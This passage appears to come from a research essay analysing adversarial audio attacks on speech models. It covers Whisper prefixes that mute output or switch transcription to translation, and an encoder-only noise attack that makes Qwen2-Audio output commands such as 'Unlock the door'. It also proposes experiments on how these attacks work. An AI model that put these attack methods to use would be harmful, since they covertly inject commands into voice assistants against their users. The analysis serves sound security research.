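They tested that explanation by measuring where the end token lies among ordinary words in each model's vocabulary vectors, and set a limit on how much its position could differ between two models that share a sound for it. The explanation requires the differences to exceed that limit, but four of the five pairs of multilingual models on which they tried transferring prefixes are within it. Those four pairs could still have a shared sound, since training on one model might not find it, but the measurement doesn't explain why the prefixes failed to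 transfer.

The muting prefix's effect also depends on the rest of the input. Raina and colleagues trained the prefix on English transcription, then used it while Whisper translated speech in four languages. The table gives the share of recordings it muted.

| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
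| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

For English transcription, the medium model's prefix muted at least 95% of recordings in each of four collections. It muted fewer when the test changed both the task and the speech language, so the drop could come from either change or both. If the prefix were a true end token in sound, it should work whatever the prompt says, so the medium model's results fit better with a prefix that adds evidence to the rest of the input.

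There is better evidence that noise can act as speech. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, the attackers first had a computer voice say a phrase such as "Unlock the door" and passed it through Qwen2-Audio's encoder. They then optimised one quiet noise, for adding to any recording, so that the encoder's output would resemble the output for the spoken phrase. The loss was

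(1/L) Σₜ (1 − cos(Aₜ, Bₜ))

where Aₜ is the encoder's vector at position t for the altered recording, Bₜ is the vector for the spoken phrase, and L is the number of positions. The loss is zero when all the vectors point in the same directions.

The attackers made Qwen2-Audio output exactly "Unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings on average, without using gradients from the language model. Random noise never produced the phrase. The rate for "Hey Qwen" was 72.8%, with common misspellings allowed. Adversarial noise can therefore reach the language model in much the same form as real speech. However, the experiment changed only the output text and did not try to switch the task or the language.

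The translating prefix may act as spoken words, but that can explain at most part of its effect. The stock opening that Raina and Gales found in many Russian translations looks like invented speech, but most of the switched Russian outputs didn't have it, and the French outputs had few extra words. One test would be to put a recorded English sentence before French speech, with the French and transcribe tokens fixed. If Whisper transcribed the English sentence and then translated the French, English words in the audio would be enough to cause the switch.

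The decoder's prompt tokens also draw on the encoder's vectors, so a prefix can change the internal vector at the task token's position before the decoder writes any words. To test whether the prefix acts like the translate token, an experimenter could save the vectors at that position from an attacked run and put them into a run on the clean recording. If Whisper then translated, the prefix would be working largely by making the "transcribe" token act like "translate". If it still transcribed, the prefix would have to act elsewhere, for example directly on the choice of each word.

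### The decoder's own words

The remaining hypothesis is that the audio prefix only has to override the instructions at the start of the output. Once the decoder has written "the train", more English becomes likelier, since most of the texts it trained on presumably stay in one language. This would explain the all-or-nothing pattern in Raina and Gales's results, because whichever language came first would tend to continue.

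For most outputs to stay in one language, the chance of switching at each word must be very low. If each word after the first in a 20-word sentence had a 2% chance of switching the language, only 68% of sentences would stay in one language. For 95% to do so, the chance would have to be below 0.3%.

Olivier and Raj's targeted attacks give some support to the idea that the start matters most, since the first token of "OK Google, browse to evil.com" was the hardest to change. But those attacks used English speech and did not involve switching languages. The first token may also be hard to change simply because no earlier words help predict it, whereas "Google" is already fairly likely after "OK".

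When the muting prefix failed to silence the medium model completely, it still shortened the average output from 43 words to 25, mostly because the model left words out. The prefix therefore kept affecting those outputs after the first token. If a translating prefix also kept pushing toward English throughout the sentence, some outputs should begin in French and change to English partway. Raina and Gales found hardly any sign of this, which is indirect evidence that the French words already written may make a switch less likely.

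The language confusion attack provides evidence against the hypothesis, because its mixed transcripts of Armenian and Lithuanian speech show that the words Whisper has already written don't always keep it in one language. Those words may have a strong effect only in languages that the decoder writes fluently, such as English and French. In the mixed transcripts, the wrong language token and the sound also push the decoder towards different languages at every word, and a translating prefix may not create such a conflict.

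An experimenter could test the hypothesis without adversarial audio. They would give Whisper clean French speech with the French and transcribe tokens, insert the first one, two or five words of Whisper's own English translation after the prompt, and let the decoder continue. If one or two words kept nearly every output in English, an adversarial prefix would only need to control those first words. If the output usually went back to French, the prefix would have to keep influencing the decoder throughout the sentence.

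The same experiment can be run in reverse, with the strong prefix in the audio and the first few French words already written. If the decoder continued in French, its own words would outweigh the prefix. If it switched to English, the prefix would still be influencing the output. A third version would use the prefixed audio only for the first few words, then replace the encoder's vectors with those for the clean recording. With either French or English text already written, this would show how much the rest of the output depends on the audio and how much on the decoder's own words.
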